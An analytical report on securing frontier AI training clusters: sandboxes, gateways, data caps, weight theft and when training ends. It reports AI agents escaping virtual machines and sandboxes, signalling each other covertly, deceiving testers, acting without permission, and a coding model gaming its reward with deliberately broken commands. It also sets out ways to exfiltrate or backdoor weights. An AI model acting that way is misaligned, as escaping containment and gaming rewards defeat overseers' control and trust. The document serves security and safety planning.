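The gateway and the software around it need as much care as the sandboxes. Text from a sandbox can't carry the weights out, but it may come from hostile code, and a flaw in the program that reads it could give an attacker a foothold near the weights. Model outputs passing the other way could also compromise the software that handles them. OpenAI now requires strong isolation both for programs that run model-written code and for software that "could be compromised while processing model outputs". A gateway fits the second description, so its code should be short, and it should accept only a few simple formats and run on a machine that holds no weights. Plain text is the easiest format to check, while screenshots are harder because image decoders are more complicated.

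Sandboxes also need their own servers. A laboratory could run them on idle ordinary processors in its GPU servers, but it would then be relying on virtual machines alone to keep them apart from the weights. Engadget reports that test agents at OpenAI found ways out of the virtual machines meant to contain them, and that some passed information to each other through a shared processor. Separate servers cost little compared with the GPUs.

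Monitoring adds to the hardware inside the boundary. OpenAI uses small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, so they have to run where the model runs. The detectors pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators that read the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20 percent of the compute used for the inference being monitored. For a rollout fleet the size of Beam's, that would be equivalent to about 1,700 more GPUs inside the boundary.

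### How much text a large fleet writes

Suppose 100,000 rollouts run at once and each produces 50 tokens a second:

100,000 × 50 = 5 million tokens a second

5 million × 2.2 bytes = 11 MB a second

11 MB × 86,400 seconds = 0.95 TB a day

Recording which token the model chose from a vocabulary of about 200,000 takes 2.2 bytes, since log₂(200,000) is about 17.6 bits. Ordinary text takes roughly four bytes a token, which would bring the total to 1.7 TB a day.

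These inputs are realistic. Beam's run ran 110,000 rollouts at once on at most 8,576 GPUs, or about 13 per GPU. If each rollout generates 50 tokens a second, a GPU would produce about 640 tokens a second, which is plausible for current chips. Agents pause while their commands run. If only 76.5 percent of the rollouts are generating text at any moment, as in the software task that Zhang and colleagues measured, the total falls to about 0.73 TB a day.

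If the model has one trillion parameters at one byte each, the fleet writes about as much data each day as the model's weights contain. A connection with enough bandwidth for all that text could therefore carry out the weights in about a day. A cap on outgoing data limits only the number of bytes, so it can't be used to distinguish a day of legitimate text from a stolen copy of the model.

Most of this text doesn't have to cross, because the sandbox needs the commands but not the reasoning that precedes them. The share that does cross depends on the tasks. A model that writes pages of reasoning before each short command might send out 2 percent of its tokens, while one that writes whole files through its tools might send out 20 percent.

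| Share of tokens that cross | Outgoing text per day | Time to use up 50 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 950 GB | 1.3 hours |
| 20% | 190 GB | 6.3 hours |
| 10% | 95 GB | 13 hours |
| 5% | 48 GB | 25 hours |
| 2% | 19 GB | 2.6 days |

RAND's monthly cap at SL5 is 50 GB. The fleet would use that up in less than three days even if it sent out only 2 percent of its text. To stay within the cap, it could send out only about 0.18 percent, or 18 tokens from a 10,000-token attempt, which is barely enough for one short command.

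### Why a cap suits a small stage

The same cap would hardly affect the kind of final stage that the argument for partial isolation assumes. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning generated an estimated 460 million tokens in its whole RL stage, or about 1 GB at 2.2 bytes per token. Sending all of that text across the boundary would use only 2 percent of a month's allowance. The fleet of 100,000 rollouts generates the same amount in a minute and a half.

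A run of Prime Intellect's size falls in between. It makes 4,096 attempts in every 25-minute step and, assuming 10,000 tokens per attempt, would produce about 156 GB a month. If a tenth of that crossed, the run would send out 16 GB, well within the cap. The large fleet would send out about 2,850 GB, or 57 times the cap.

A laboratory with a large fleet could raise the cap to fit its needs, but that would remove most of the protection. Suppose it allows 100 GB a day, just above what the fleet needs if a tenth of its text crosses. An intruder who controlled the rollout machines could use the whole allowance to take a one-terabyte model in ten days. If a compressed copy a tenth of that size were good enough, the theft would take one day, compared with two months under the SL5 cap.

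An intruder who used the whole allowance would halt training, and somebody would notice. One who used 1 percent of it would need 100 days to extract the compressed copy, which is longer than most published RL runs. A cap on a large fleet can therefore still slow a thief who wants to stay hidden, but the total volume would look normal, so the laboratory has to examine the traffic itself to detect the theft.

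Larger models are better protected at a given level of traffic. If the weights took up 10 TB, the same fleet would need more than ten days to write that much text. But training a larger model may also take more rollouts and longer attempts, so a laboratory can't assume that the ratio of weight size to traffic will improve.

The laboratory could examine the traffic by checking that the model really wrote it. It would record the random numbers used to choose each token, and a separate trusted machine would rerun a sample of attempts and compare the results. If an intruder had replaced commands with pieces of the weights, the rerun would not match. Checking 1 percent of the attempts would add about 1 percent to the computing used to generate text. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because large GPU systems don't always repeat a calculation exactly, and an intruder could hide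 some data within that allowance. The method would still make theft much slower than counting bytes would, but it would need testing at this scale.

### Putting the sandboxes inside a second boundary

The draft SL5 Standard offers another solution by putting both the Weight Enclaves and the machines that run model-written code inside one air gap, with a second boundary around the enclaves. A laboratory following this plan could set a high data limit on the inner boundary, so that tool calls pass freely, and a low one on the outer boundary. An intruder could then move pieces of the weights from the enclave to the sandboxes' network but would still have no easy way to get them off the isolated network. Tool calls would not count towards the 50 GB a month, because they never leave that network.

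Putting the sandboxes inside the air gap deals with the volume of text better than any single cap can, but the laboratory again has to import everything they use. Separating the sandboxes from the weights was meant to avoid this by letting the sandboxes keep their connections while the weights were locked away.

Keeping the weights apart from the sandboxes does not limit what commands can do once they reach a sandbox, so a model whose sandbox has internet access can still act on other people's systems. This separation would not have prevented two incidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI models under test reached outside systems despite restrictions on their access, and in September a model in training did the same on a smaller scale, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*.

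OpenAI places its main security boundary around the sandbox. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) quotes the company as defining "a strict security boundary around the resources the agent is authorized to use", which has to hold even against sustained attempts to cross it. The boundary is strict because models in training may not have finished their safety and alignment training, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

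A laboratory worried about both theft and escape therefore needs two boundaries, one to keep intruders away from the weights and one to keep the model's commands away from the outside world. The traffic between the two boundaries is easy to describe and can be logged in full. A laboratory worried only about theft could leave the sandboxes online, accept a loose cap and rely on checking the text. If it were worried only about escape, it could take the sandboxes offline and leave the rest of the cluster as it is, which is the mildest of the three grades of isolation.

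### The connections that a working cluster keeps

A training cluster normally exchanges some data with the outside even when its sandboxes are offline, because people have to run it. According to Business Standard, OpenAI reduced its clusters' connections after July but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication.

Metrics are the readings engineers use to judge whether a run is healthy, such as chip temperatures, network errors and average scores. If each of 10,500 chips, the number in Beam's RL run, reports 100 readings of 8 bytes every ten seconds, the cluster produces about 73 GB of readings a day, close to the 95 GB of tool calls calculated for the large fleet. A laboratory can keep the detailed readings inside and send out a summary, which would come to about 2 GB a month at a thousand numbers every ten seconds.

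A log of a rollout may include everything the model wrote, including its reasoning. If a laboratory sends complete transcripts to an outside logging service, all 0.95 TB of text a day leaves the cluster after all. The logs and the monitoring systems that read them therefore have to stay inside the cluster with the weights.

Authentication checks the identity of each person or machine that asks for access. Its messages are tiny, but it needs a reply, so it has to run on a server inside the boundary or keep a two-way connection to one outside. Metrics and logs don't need a reply, so they could leave through a data diode, which lets nothing back in.

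These connections were a weakness. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to search its own training systems for faults, and they found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", Business Standard reports. The faults gave the agents limited forms of internet access. The company says it has since patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and told the vendors about the faults. OpenAI had written in August that it designed its controls so that one compromised program or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet. But in September, a single configuration error was apparently enough to give a model limited access. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers.

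### Whether OpenAI's cluster is cut off

OpenAI has publicly described the remaining connections in different ways. On October 23, 2026, according to Diario TI, the company said the system was not completely separated from outside networks because running and monitoring experiments required some connections. On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed three kinds of containment: sandboxes that restrict what the model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network perimeters that "cut the entire cluster off from the internet".

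Between the two dates, OpenAI may have closed the last connections, which it had reason to do after its own agents found faults in nearly all of them. Or nothing may have changed, and the November wording may be looser. A cluster can have no route to the public internet and still keep private, filtered links to a few chosen services, such as a system that stores measurements. Engineers could fairly describe that cluster as cut off from the internet or as not fully separated from outside networks.

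The second explanation seems more likely. In November, OpenAI presented the perimeters as part of the restructuring that followed the Hugging Face incident, the same work it had described in October. In its October message on X, reproduced by ETV Bharat, OpenAI said it had removed live internet access "for all frontier models during training". That statement also concerned what the models could reach, and OpenAI promised nothing about the machines around them. But the November phrase covers the entire cluster and mentions no exceptions, so the discrepancy remains until OpenAI lists which connections are left and what each one can carry.

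Outsiders have so far confirmed little of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety. Earlier in 2026, they found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of unmonitored actions. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

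### Why this is not an air gap

On either reading of the November statement, OpenAI has not claimed an air gap, since even a filtered connection for metrics or an engineer's login from the office would rule one out. Its arrangement is closer to the middle grade of isolation, a closed cluster with a few managed connections, though it is unclear whether those connections have the hardware limits that RAND describes. In an earlier post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, OpenAI called "airgap" an underspecified term and favoured flexible network isolation.

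If a cluster has managed connections, an outside attacker can probe the services at the other end of them at any hour, from any country. To attack an air-gapped cluster, the same person has to get a disk, a device or an accomplice into the building. A model trying to get out can test a managed connection thousands of times, but in an air-gapped cluster it can use only the files and people that cross the gap.

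The difference also matters to the staff who watch the run. In August, OpenAI said it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The Straits Times reported that in the September incident, a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes on Slack, an outside company's messaging service. A warning about a model in training had therefore reached an outside service, though it may have passed through other OpenAI systems first.

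The alert was fast, but the automatic shutdown failed, and Diario TI reports that someone cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later. A working automatic stop needs no outside connection, because the monitor and the machines it halts are both inside the boundary. A laboratory that wanted an air gap could rely on such a stop for the first response and keep a few people on site around the clock to decide what to do next. Until the automatic stop is reliable, the laboratory has a strong reason to keep the connection that reaches its staff at home.

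## Whether there is still a final stage

The third premise in the case for partial isolation is that the last stage of training is distinct from what comes before and after it. If it is, a laboratory can schedule one date to cut the secure hall's connections and another to restore them.

Every model has a final stage in the sense that it has a last update. But developers keep training models after release, make several products from one model, and use older models to train new ones. "The end of training" can therefore mean at least four periods, which may start months apart.

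### Four definitions and four dates

The final stage could be:

1. the last change to the weights before release
2. all post-training, from the day pre-training ends
3. everything after the model crosses a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the developer has set in advance
4. everything after the weights become worth stealing.

A hypothetical model costs $1 million per day to train. Pre-training lasts 90 days. The developer then spends ten days on mid-training, which is more pre-training on an existing model, usually to add recent facts or specialist knowledge. RL takes 60 days, and a final round of safety training takes ten. After 20 days of testing, the developer releases the model on day 190.

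The developer also tests for dangerous abilities every 14 days, and the model first exceeds the threshold in the day-126 test. Stealing the weights would cost a capable thief about $10 million.

| Definition of the final stage | First day | Days of training in the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Last change before release | 170 | 1 |
| All post-training | 91, or 101 if mid-training counts as pre-training | 80 or 70 |
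| After the capability threshold | 126 | 45 |
| After the weights are worth stealing | 11 | 160 |

The first definition is hard to apply because nobody can recognise the last update when it happens. If a test on day 180 reveals a fault and the developer trains for another week, the update on day 170 was not the last. A model that is never released has no final stage under this definition. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped it in September, after tests in which it deceived people more often than its predecessor and continued tasks without asking permission, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Its weights still had to be stored while staff tested it, and they would have been worth stealing whether or not the model had a release date.

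Thiergart and colleagues envision SL5 mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a laboratory to get more and more of a model's value from using it internally and less from selling it. It could keep its best model in-house for months, with no release date from which to count back to a final stage.

Mid-training blurs even the second definition, which looks clearer than the first. Kourabi and Patel explain that developers feed rollouts from earlier RL runs into mid-training, so the output of one model's "last" stage becomes training data for an earlier stage of the next model. Meta used a trillion tokens to mid-train a recent coding model, and Kourabi and Patel expect OpenAI to use five to ten times as many. That would be 21 to 42 percent of the text in Beam's pre-training run.

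Pre-training also contributes to alignment, which people associate with the end of training. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the mix of its pre-training data to the grading during RL. A laboratory that isolated only post-training to protect the period in which a model learns how to behave would miss part of that period.

For security, the most natural way to define the final stage is by a capability threshold, which the SL5 Standard uses to decide which models it covers. But when that stage starts depends on which ability the developer measures. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both models OpenAI released in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity. It also reports that Astra was OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement,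 the ability to speed up the development of new AI. Isolation triggered by the cybersecurity rating would therefore have covered both models, while isolation triggered by the self-improvement rating would presumably have covered only Astra.

Periodic tests also don't show exactly when a model crossed the threshold. The invented model passed the test on day 112 and failed it on day 126, so its developer may have up to two weeks of checkpoints above the threshold on connected machines. An old checkpoint can even cross the threshold without further training if somebody finds better instructions or tools for it.

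Under the fourth definition, the start of the final stage depends on the thief. By the end of day 10 the developer has spent $10 million, as much as the theft would cost, so a thief who can finish the training has a motive from day 11. A thief without thousands of chips has no use for a half-trained model and would wait for a finished one. The SL5 Standard assumes attackers with budgets of up to $1 billion, and a state that wants to catch up with a rival may not weigh costs this way. Weights can also stop being worth stealing, for example when another company publishes an equally good model.

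### A released model as the starting point

The definitions differ even more when a developer starts from a model it has already released. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training and RL drove the improvement for 18 months. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. If Kourabi and Patel are right, GPT-5's last update came shortly before August 2025, but its post-training began at least 15 months earlier, and the weights were already worth stealing before then.

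During those 15 months, copies of GPT-4o were answering customers on connected servers. An air gap around GPT-5's RL would have protected the large improvement over GPT-4o, but not the base model.

A company that starts from someone else's open model is in a simpler position. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same open checkpoint, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Because that checkpoint is public, a thief would want only what Cursor added after Moonshot had finished. The period worth protecting therefore starts at almost the same time as post-training. This final stage covers everything Cursor does to the model, so isolating it would mean isolating the company's entire training operation.

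### Several products from one base

In the simplest kind of branching, the developer sells one trained model as several products. Anthropic sells its most capable model under two names. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as "the same underlying model", with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Mythos lacks those safeguards and is available only to authorised organisations, as Gangwar (2026) explains in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*. If the safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers, as the wording suggests, a thief who copied the weights from a Fable server would have Mythos too. The two products would then share one final stage, and both would be only as well protected as the more widely used one.

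Other branches involve substantial extra training. Kourabi and Patel describe separate OpenAI programmes for a computer-using agent, a mathematics model and the consumer chatbot. The chatbot gets training from all of the programmes, plus some of its own aimed at behaviour. OpenAI then pools data from the programmes and uses it in mid-training, which improves performance on all kinds of task. Because the branches split from a common base and later contribute to the next base, none of them is the final stage in any useful sense.

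A laboratory could isolate only the most capable branch. But most of what a thief wants from that branch is in the shared base, and every team that works on a branch needs a copy. Suppose there are three branches, each with an independent 2 percent chance a year of losing its weights. The chance that the shared base leaks is:

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9 percent

Isolating one branch perfectly would lower this only to about 4 percent.

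### A smaller model that learns from a larger one

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on answers written by a larger one, the teacher. The student can acquire in days an ability that took the teacher months of RL.

This is a particular problem for the third definition. A student may go from harmless to above the threshold between two fortnightly tests, because the slow part of the training was already done on the teacher. It also makes it hard to say which model's final stage matters. The student's post-training is short and easy to isolate, but the valuable learning happened during the teacher's RL, perhaps six months earlier and in another building.

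The student needs the teacher's answers, so staff have to carry them across if the teacher is inside an air gap and the student is outside it. Ten billion tokens at four bytes each come to 40 GB, which fits within RAND's monthly cap for SL5. One month's allowance could be enough text to teach a smaller model much of what the larger one has learned. The SL5 Standard protects a model's outputs partly for this reason.

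The student can also be nearly as good as its teacher. According to InfoCity, GPT-6.2 Sol trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than half a percent on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, at about a fifth of the cost. Sol may or may not be a distilled version of Astra, but in either case a laboratory that put Astra behind an air gap and left a model like Sol in the connected part would lose much of the benefit of isolation, at least for programming.

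### A model that learns from its customers

Cursor has gone furthest in removing the final stage of training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains its coding model on what customers do with it. Cursor had already used the method for Tab, which completes code as a programmer types.

Each cycle starts with a released checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with it and turns customers' reactions into scores, for instance by checking whether an edit stays in the customer's code. It then calculates an update, tests the new version to make sure nothing has become significantly worse, and releases it. Cursor says that it can ship an improved version "as often as every five hours", which at full speed would be 144 versions in 30 days.

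The gains per comparison are modest. In tests that gave customers different versions of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and customers sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Cursor still has a clear reason to use real customers. A simulated environment can reproduce a programmer's computer quite well but simulates the programmer badly, and using real customers removes that error.

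Neither definition gives the laboratory useful start and end dates for this model's final stage. Under the first, the stage lasts at most five hours and then starts again. Under the second, it began when the base model's pre-training ended and will last until Cursor retires the model.

An air gap would also break the loop, because the customers are the environment. A laboratory could carry their data in once a week, train on it for a week and carry the new version out. The five-hour cycle would then take 14 days, 67 times as long. Jackson and colleagues want to keep staleness close to zero, because the signal is noisy even with fresh data and older data make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. If the model took up one terabyte, releasing it every five hours would also send out 4.8 TB a day, 96 times RAND's monthly cap.

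The loop needs people as well as data. Composer learned to issue broken commands on purpose when it was likely to fail, because Cursor threw away any attempt containing one. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the customer questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Staff noticed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the scoring rule. They would have noticed later if the model had been trained in a sealed hall with weekly deliveries.

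Frontier models may not follow the same path. Cursor's is the clearest public account of such rapid updates, and a company with a more capable model would probably want far longer than a few hours to test each version for dangerous behaviour. The cycle may also slow down by itself. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, so customers would respond every few hours or less often, though each response would be to a complete piece of work. But they are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would increase the number of branches as well as updates.

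### How often new models came out in 2026

The largest developers release models less often than Cursor, but still at short intervals.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 | |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | |
| September 3 | | GPT-6 Astra |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | |
| Late September | | GPT-6 Sol and Luna; GPT-6.1 Astra dropped on September 28 |
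| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | |
| November 17 | | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |

Anthropic's five releases came an average of 38 days apart. The gaps were 84 and 69 days within the Fable line and 60 days between the two Opus models. OpenAI released models even more often in September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) described the company as releasing models "at breakneck speed", with Sol and Luna following Astra within weeks. When OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a spokesperson said more models were in development and would come out soon, according to *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* (Israel National News). The next two arrived on November 17, 50 days after the cancellation (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*).

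These dates don't prove that either company trains continuously. Different teams can train two models at the same time, in separate runs that each have a clear beginning and end, and the company can space out the launches. Launch dates also move for reasons unrelated to training. Gangwar notes that government directives forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw earlier Fable and Mythos models, and OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests. A new version number doesn't necessarily mean a long new training run either. Fable 5.2 produces text up to 30 percent faster than Fable 5.1 and costs less, and some of that may come from better software for running the model.

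The launch dates are more useful for limiting what an isolated stage could look like. For the invented model, RL, safety training and testing take 90 days, which is longer than either gap between Fable releases. If Anthropic's schedule resembles the invented one, its staff start RL on the next Fable before the last one comes out, and a hall closed for the whole period would never open. If Anthropic works much faster, the hall could open between models, but only for a few weeks at a time. Anthropic could also be doing most of the RL once and adding a short round for each version. The launch dates don't show which of these is the case.

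Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised. A developer in that position can train the same checkpoint further, which extends the final stage. It can also go back to an earlier checkpoint or start again with different pre-training data, which returns the work to stages that, under partial isolation, happen on connected machines.

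### One crossing a week in each direction

Suppose a laboratory accepts that its training never really stops but isolates the last part anyway, in a hall with a perfect air gap. Every Monday, staff carry the newest checkpoint into the hall from the connected part of the laboratory. The model gets RL and safety training there, and every Friday staff carry a finished copy out to the servers that handle customer requests.

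A thief who breaks into the connected part can now steal almost all of the model, by taking either Monday's checkpoint before it enters the hall or Friday's copy after it leaves. At most a week of training exists only in the hall. At the hypothetical model's $1 million a day, that week costs $7 million, about 4 percent of the $170 million the developer has spent. The developer could guard the checkpoints and customer servers as strictly as the hall, but most of the company would then be inside the boundary.

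The limit on outgoing data also stops mattering. Four one-terabyte copies a month are 80 times RAND's cap, so they have to leave on disks that people approve, and those people can't read a trillion numbers. An insider could hide 125 GB of other material in one copy by changing only the last binary digit of each weight, probably without much harm to the model.

Traffic in the other direction carries a different risk, because an attacker on the connected side might plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until the model receives a secret signal. Checking the file's fingerprint would not reveal this, for the same reason that it fails with infected packages. Thiergart and colleagues require outside data to wait in a separate staging area for automatic screening and human review, but concede that the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers. Weights are harder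 to inspect than text, and weekly deliveries give the attacker 52 chances a year.

Containment is less affected by how often copies of the model cross the boundary. From Monday to Friday, no command the model issues can reach a machine outside. But a laboratory could get much of the same benefit from offline environments without building a hall, provided the sandboxes are secure.

The hall would still be useful as a gate. If nothing may leave without passing a fixed set of tests, someone has to make a decision every Friday, and a team under pressure can't quietly skip it. Cursor has a similar gate in software, where each new version must pass its tests before release. If proper testing takes 20 days, as it does for the invented model, a weekly schedule leaves three versions waiting at any time, and the one released on Friday is nearly three weeks old.

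### A final stage by rule

Defenders of partial isolation can answer that a laboratory can create a final stage instead of having to discover one. Software companies do this with a freeze. On a set date, they copy the current program and accept only essential fixes to that copy until it ships, while other programmers work on the next version.

A model developer could follow the same rule. It picks a candidate checkpoint on day 100, moves it into the hall with its tasks, software and stored web pages, and lets nothing else in. The candidate gets all its RL, safety training and testing there. On day 190 the developer either releases the candidate or keeps it inside. Research continues outside on other copies, and the developer saves the results for the next candidate.

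This deals with the problem of definition quite well. The laboratory sets the start of the stage at the freeze date, regardless of the base's long history or the existence of sibling models, so nobody needs to guess which update will be the last. The hall protects 70 days of training that exist nowhere else until the model comes out. That training is worth $70 million of the $170 million, or 41 percent, which is ten times as much as with weekly crossings.

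The isolation rule delays improvements. If a researcher thinks of a better scoring rule 30 days after the freeze, a team in a connected laboratory could add it to the run in progress and release the result 60 days later. Under the isolation rule, the team must wait 60 days for the next freeze and then spend 90 more inside the hall, so customers get the improvement after 150 days. With one hall and no exceptions, any idea that just misses its candidate arrives one full cycle late, here 90 days. The rule also makes it impossible to learn from customers within hours.

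One hall with a 90-day cycle also produces only about four models a year, but Anthropic released five in five months. To match that pace, an average of 38 days between releases, it would need three halls with staggered start dates or a much shorter stage.

Shortening the stage reduces what it protects. If the developer did all the RL outside and brought the candidate in only for safety training and testing, the cycle would drop to 30 days. The hall would then protect ten days of training, about 6 percent of the total cost, and the model would do all its practice with tools before entering. The delay and the protection against theft both come from the time a model spends inside with improvements that nobody outside has.

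The rule is hardest to keep when something goes wrong. A candidate that fails its tests on day 185, as GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's, may have occupied the hall for three months without producing anything to release. Staff can keep training it inside if they already have suitable tasks there. If fixing it requires a new environment or different pre-training data, they have to bring something in or start again. Managers will be tempted to allow an exception, and if they allow one every week, the laboratory will have returned to weekly crossings.

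A company that accepts a 90-day delay alone may lose customers to its rivals, though it would lose fewer if they slowed down too. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow frontier development so that safety measures could keep pace, and according to CNA, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the view. A promise to observe a common freeze period would be much more specific, and outsiders could check it only if each company let someone verify when the candidate model entered isolation and what crossed the boundary afterwards.

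## What remains of the case for isolating only part of training

A freeze rule gives a laboratory a last stage that it can isolate, but the laboratory still has to decide whether isolating it is worth the trouble. The argument for doing so began with four premises, and the first three need correcting:

1. The final stage is large. RL and the training around it probably take half or more of a model's training compute at some developers, though a smaller share of everything the laboratory computes.
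2. It is nearly self-contained. Many kinds of task can run offline, but staff still need a way to bring in new and repaired ones.
3. It is distinct only if the developer sets a date for it to begin and keeps to that date.

These premises support the conclusion that isolating the last stage is possible but expensive, which is weaker than the original conclusion. Whether the expense is justified depends on the fourth premise, that the most valuable weights do not exist before this stage.

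### What a thief can get without entering the hall

The invented model costs $1 million a day to train. Its RL and safety training happen in an isolated hall from day 101, and testing there ends on day 190. A thief who copies the day-100 checkpoint from the connected part of the laboratory gets the product of $100 million of the $170 million the developer will spend. A state with enough chips can then do its own RL, but a criminal group can't, so the hall protects nearly all of the model's value from criminals, but only until release.

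After day 190, copies of the finished model run on servers that answer customers. OpenAI has argued that models must be reachable online to be useful, for research as well as for services like ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. Suppose the connected network has a 10 percent chance a year of losing the weights and the hall has a 1 percent chance. If the model spends 90 days in the hall and then serves customers for 180 days, the chance of a leak over the whole period is:

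1 − 0.99^(90/365) × 0.9^(180/365) ≈ 5.3 percent

Without the hall, the chance would be 7.5 percent. If the customer servers were as secure as the hall, it would be 0.7 percent. The yearly chances are hypothetical, but whatever their true values, the hall cannot protect the model during the 180 days after it leaves.

The hall therefore mainly gains time, which is valuable for some models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI was reporting the flaws to V8's maintainers. A thief who had taken Astra at that point could have searched for such flaws at the same time as the defenders, whereas three months of exclusive use gives defenders a head start.

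A thief may also want the training methods, which the hall protects poorly. thezvi reports in *AI #192*, a weekly AI newsletter, that security testers got into Anthropic's Slack through weaknesses in outside companies' software, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both work mainly on Slack. An intruder there could read researchers' discussions of which scoring rules worked, even if every chip used for RL were air-gapped.

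Research costs far more than the final run. In 2024, final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. If the invented developer divides its spending the same way, it spends about $1.5 billion on other research besides its $170 million run, and the hall protects about 4 percent of the total. Much of that research will have failed, so it is worth less to a thief than it cost, though a thief who can read the results can avoid repeating the failures.

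The fourth premise, as a claim about containment, holds before the last stage but not after it. InfoCom lists incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI in which models got past their restrictions, all during tests. One of the OpenAI models involved was already on sale. A hall that opened as soon as training ended would have prevented none of these incidents, although it would have stopped a smaller incident in September, which happened during training. Such failures can also be rare and hard to spot. Anthropic found its three cases by going through more than 141,000 test runs.

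The fourth premise should therefore say that the improvements from the last stage exist only in the hall until release, and that the model can't act on outside systems while it is there. With that correction, the argument supports isolating the last stage to delay thieves by a few months and to contain the model while it stays inside.

### Working inside the boundary

Steven Adler worries about moving research teams into data centres. The draft SL5 Standard would ease this concern by allowing teams to work in a hardened office in a city, but they would still have to be inside the isolation boundary because RL needs constant attention from many people.

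Suppose a researcher needs ten attempts, at two hours each, to repair a scoring rule that the model has learned to exploit. On a connected system, the repair takes two and a half working days. If every new version has to wait a day for review before it enters the hall, the waiting alone takes ten days. The researcher can avoid the wait by doing the whole repair inside the hall. So the people who change environments most often will need to work there, and according to the anonymous OpenAI engineer, thousands of people build, alter or test environments.

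Emergencies would require more staff. OpenAI pages three teams for its most serious alerts, and each would need someone on site. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and staff take holidays. The three teams would therefore need about 15 people based on site, in addition to the researchers.

The researchers' coding agents would have to move inside the boundary too. OpenAI's median researcher used these agents only modestly at the start of 2026, but by mid-August, OpenAI reports, used them daily and consumed more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. At that rate, 2,000 researchers inside the boundary would use $1.2 million of inference a day, enough to rent 17,000 to 33,000 chips around the clock at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The real number of chips would be lower, since customer prices presumably include a margin, but it could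 still be comparable to the 10,500 chips in Beam's RL run.

Agents may eventually make isolation easier. An agent inside the hall can repair a scoring rule without a security clearance or office space, so fewer people have to be there as agents do more of this work. This is probably the best answer to Adler over the next few years. But it requires trusting a capable model to change the tasks that train its successor, and the facility is built partly because nobody fully trusts such models.

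According to InfoCom, the engineer said that almost every post he made drew five to ten comments telling him to secure the sandboxes or simply unplug the models. He thought these comments showed how little the public understood about the conditions in which laboratories train and test models. Yet he reportedly called the problem tractable. The two remarks are consistent if he meant sandboxing, which can let thousands of researchers keep working at their usual desks. He doesn't seem to have said that an air gap was tractable.

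Adler also doubted that the gain would justify the burden for a company acting alone. He has a point about theft, because a thief who can't get into one leading laboratory can try another with a similar model. So the world gains little from a single air gap, though the company that built it keeps its lead. But one company's isolation does help with containment, since it protects outsiders from that company's models whatever its rivals do.

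The scientists' open letter partly addresses the problem of acting alone. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026) reported more than 400 signatories, and by October 19 InfoCom counted 499. The signatories want disconnection to be the initial default for models that can carry out cyberattacks, an international body to set containment standards, and a public record of containment failures. If every leading developer followed the same default, none would lose ground to the others. So far the letter is only a request, and a company that goes first has no assurance that the rest will follow.

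### The pauses of 2026 as evidence of cost

The closest public evidence of how much isolating late disrupts training comes from OpenAI, which interrupted its training several times in 2026 to strengthen its defences. On August 18 it announced that it had stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, rightly describes this as a pause in "some aspects" of training, because OpenAI continued smaller runs and evaluations.

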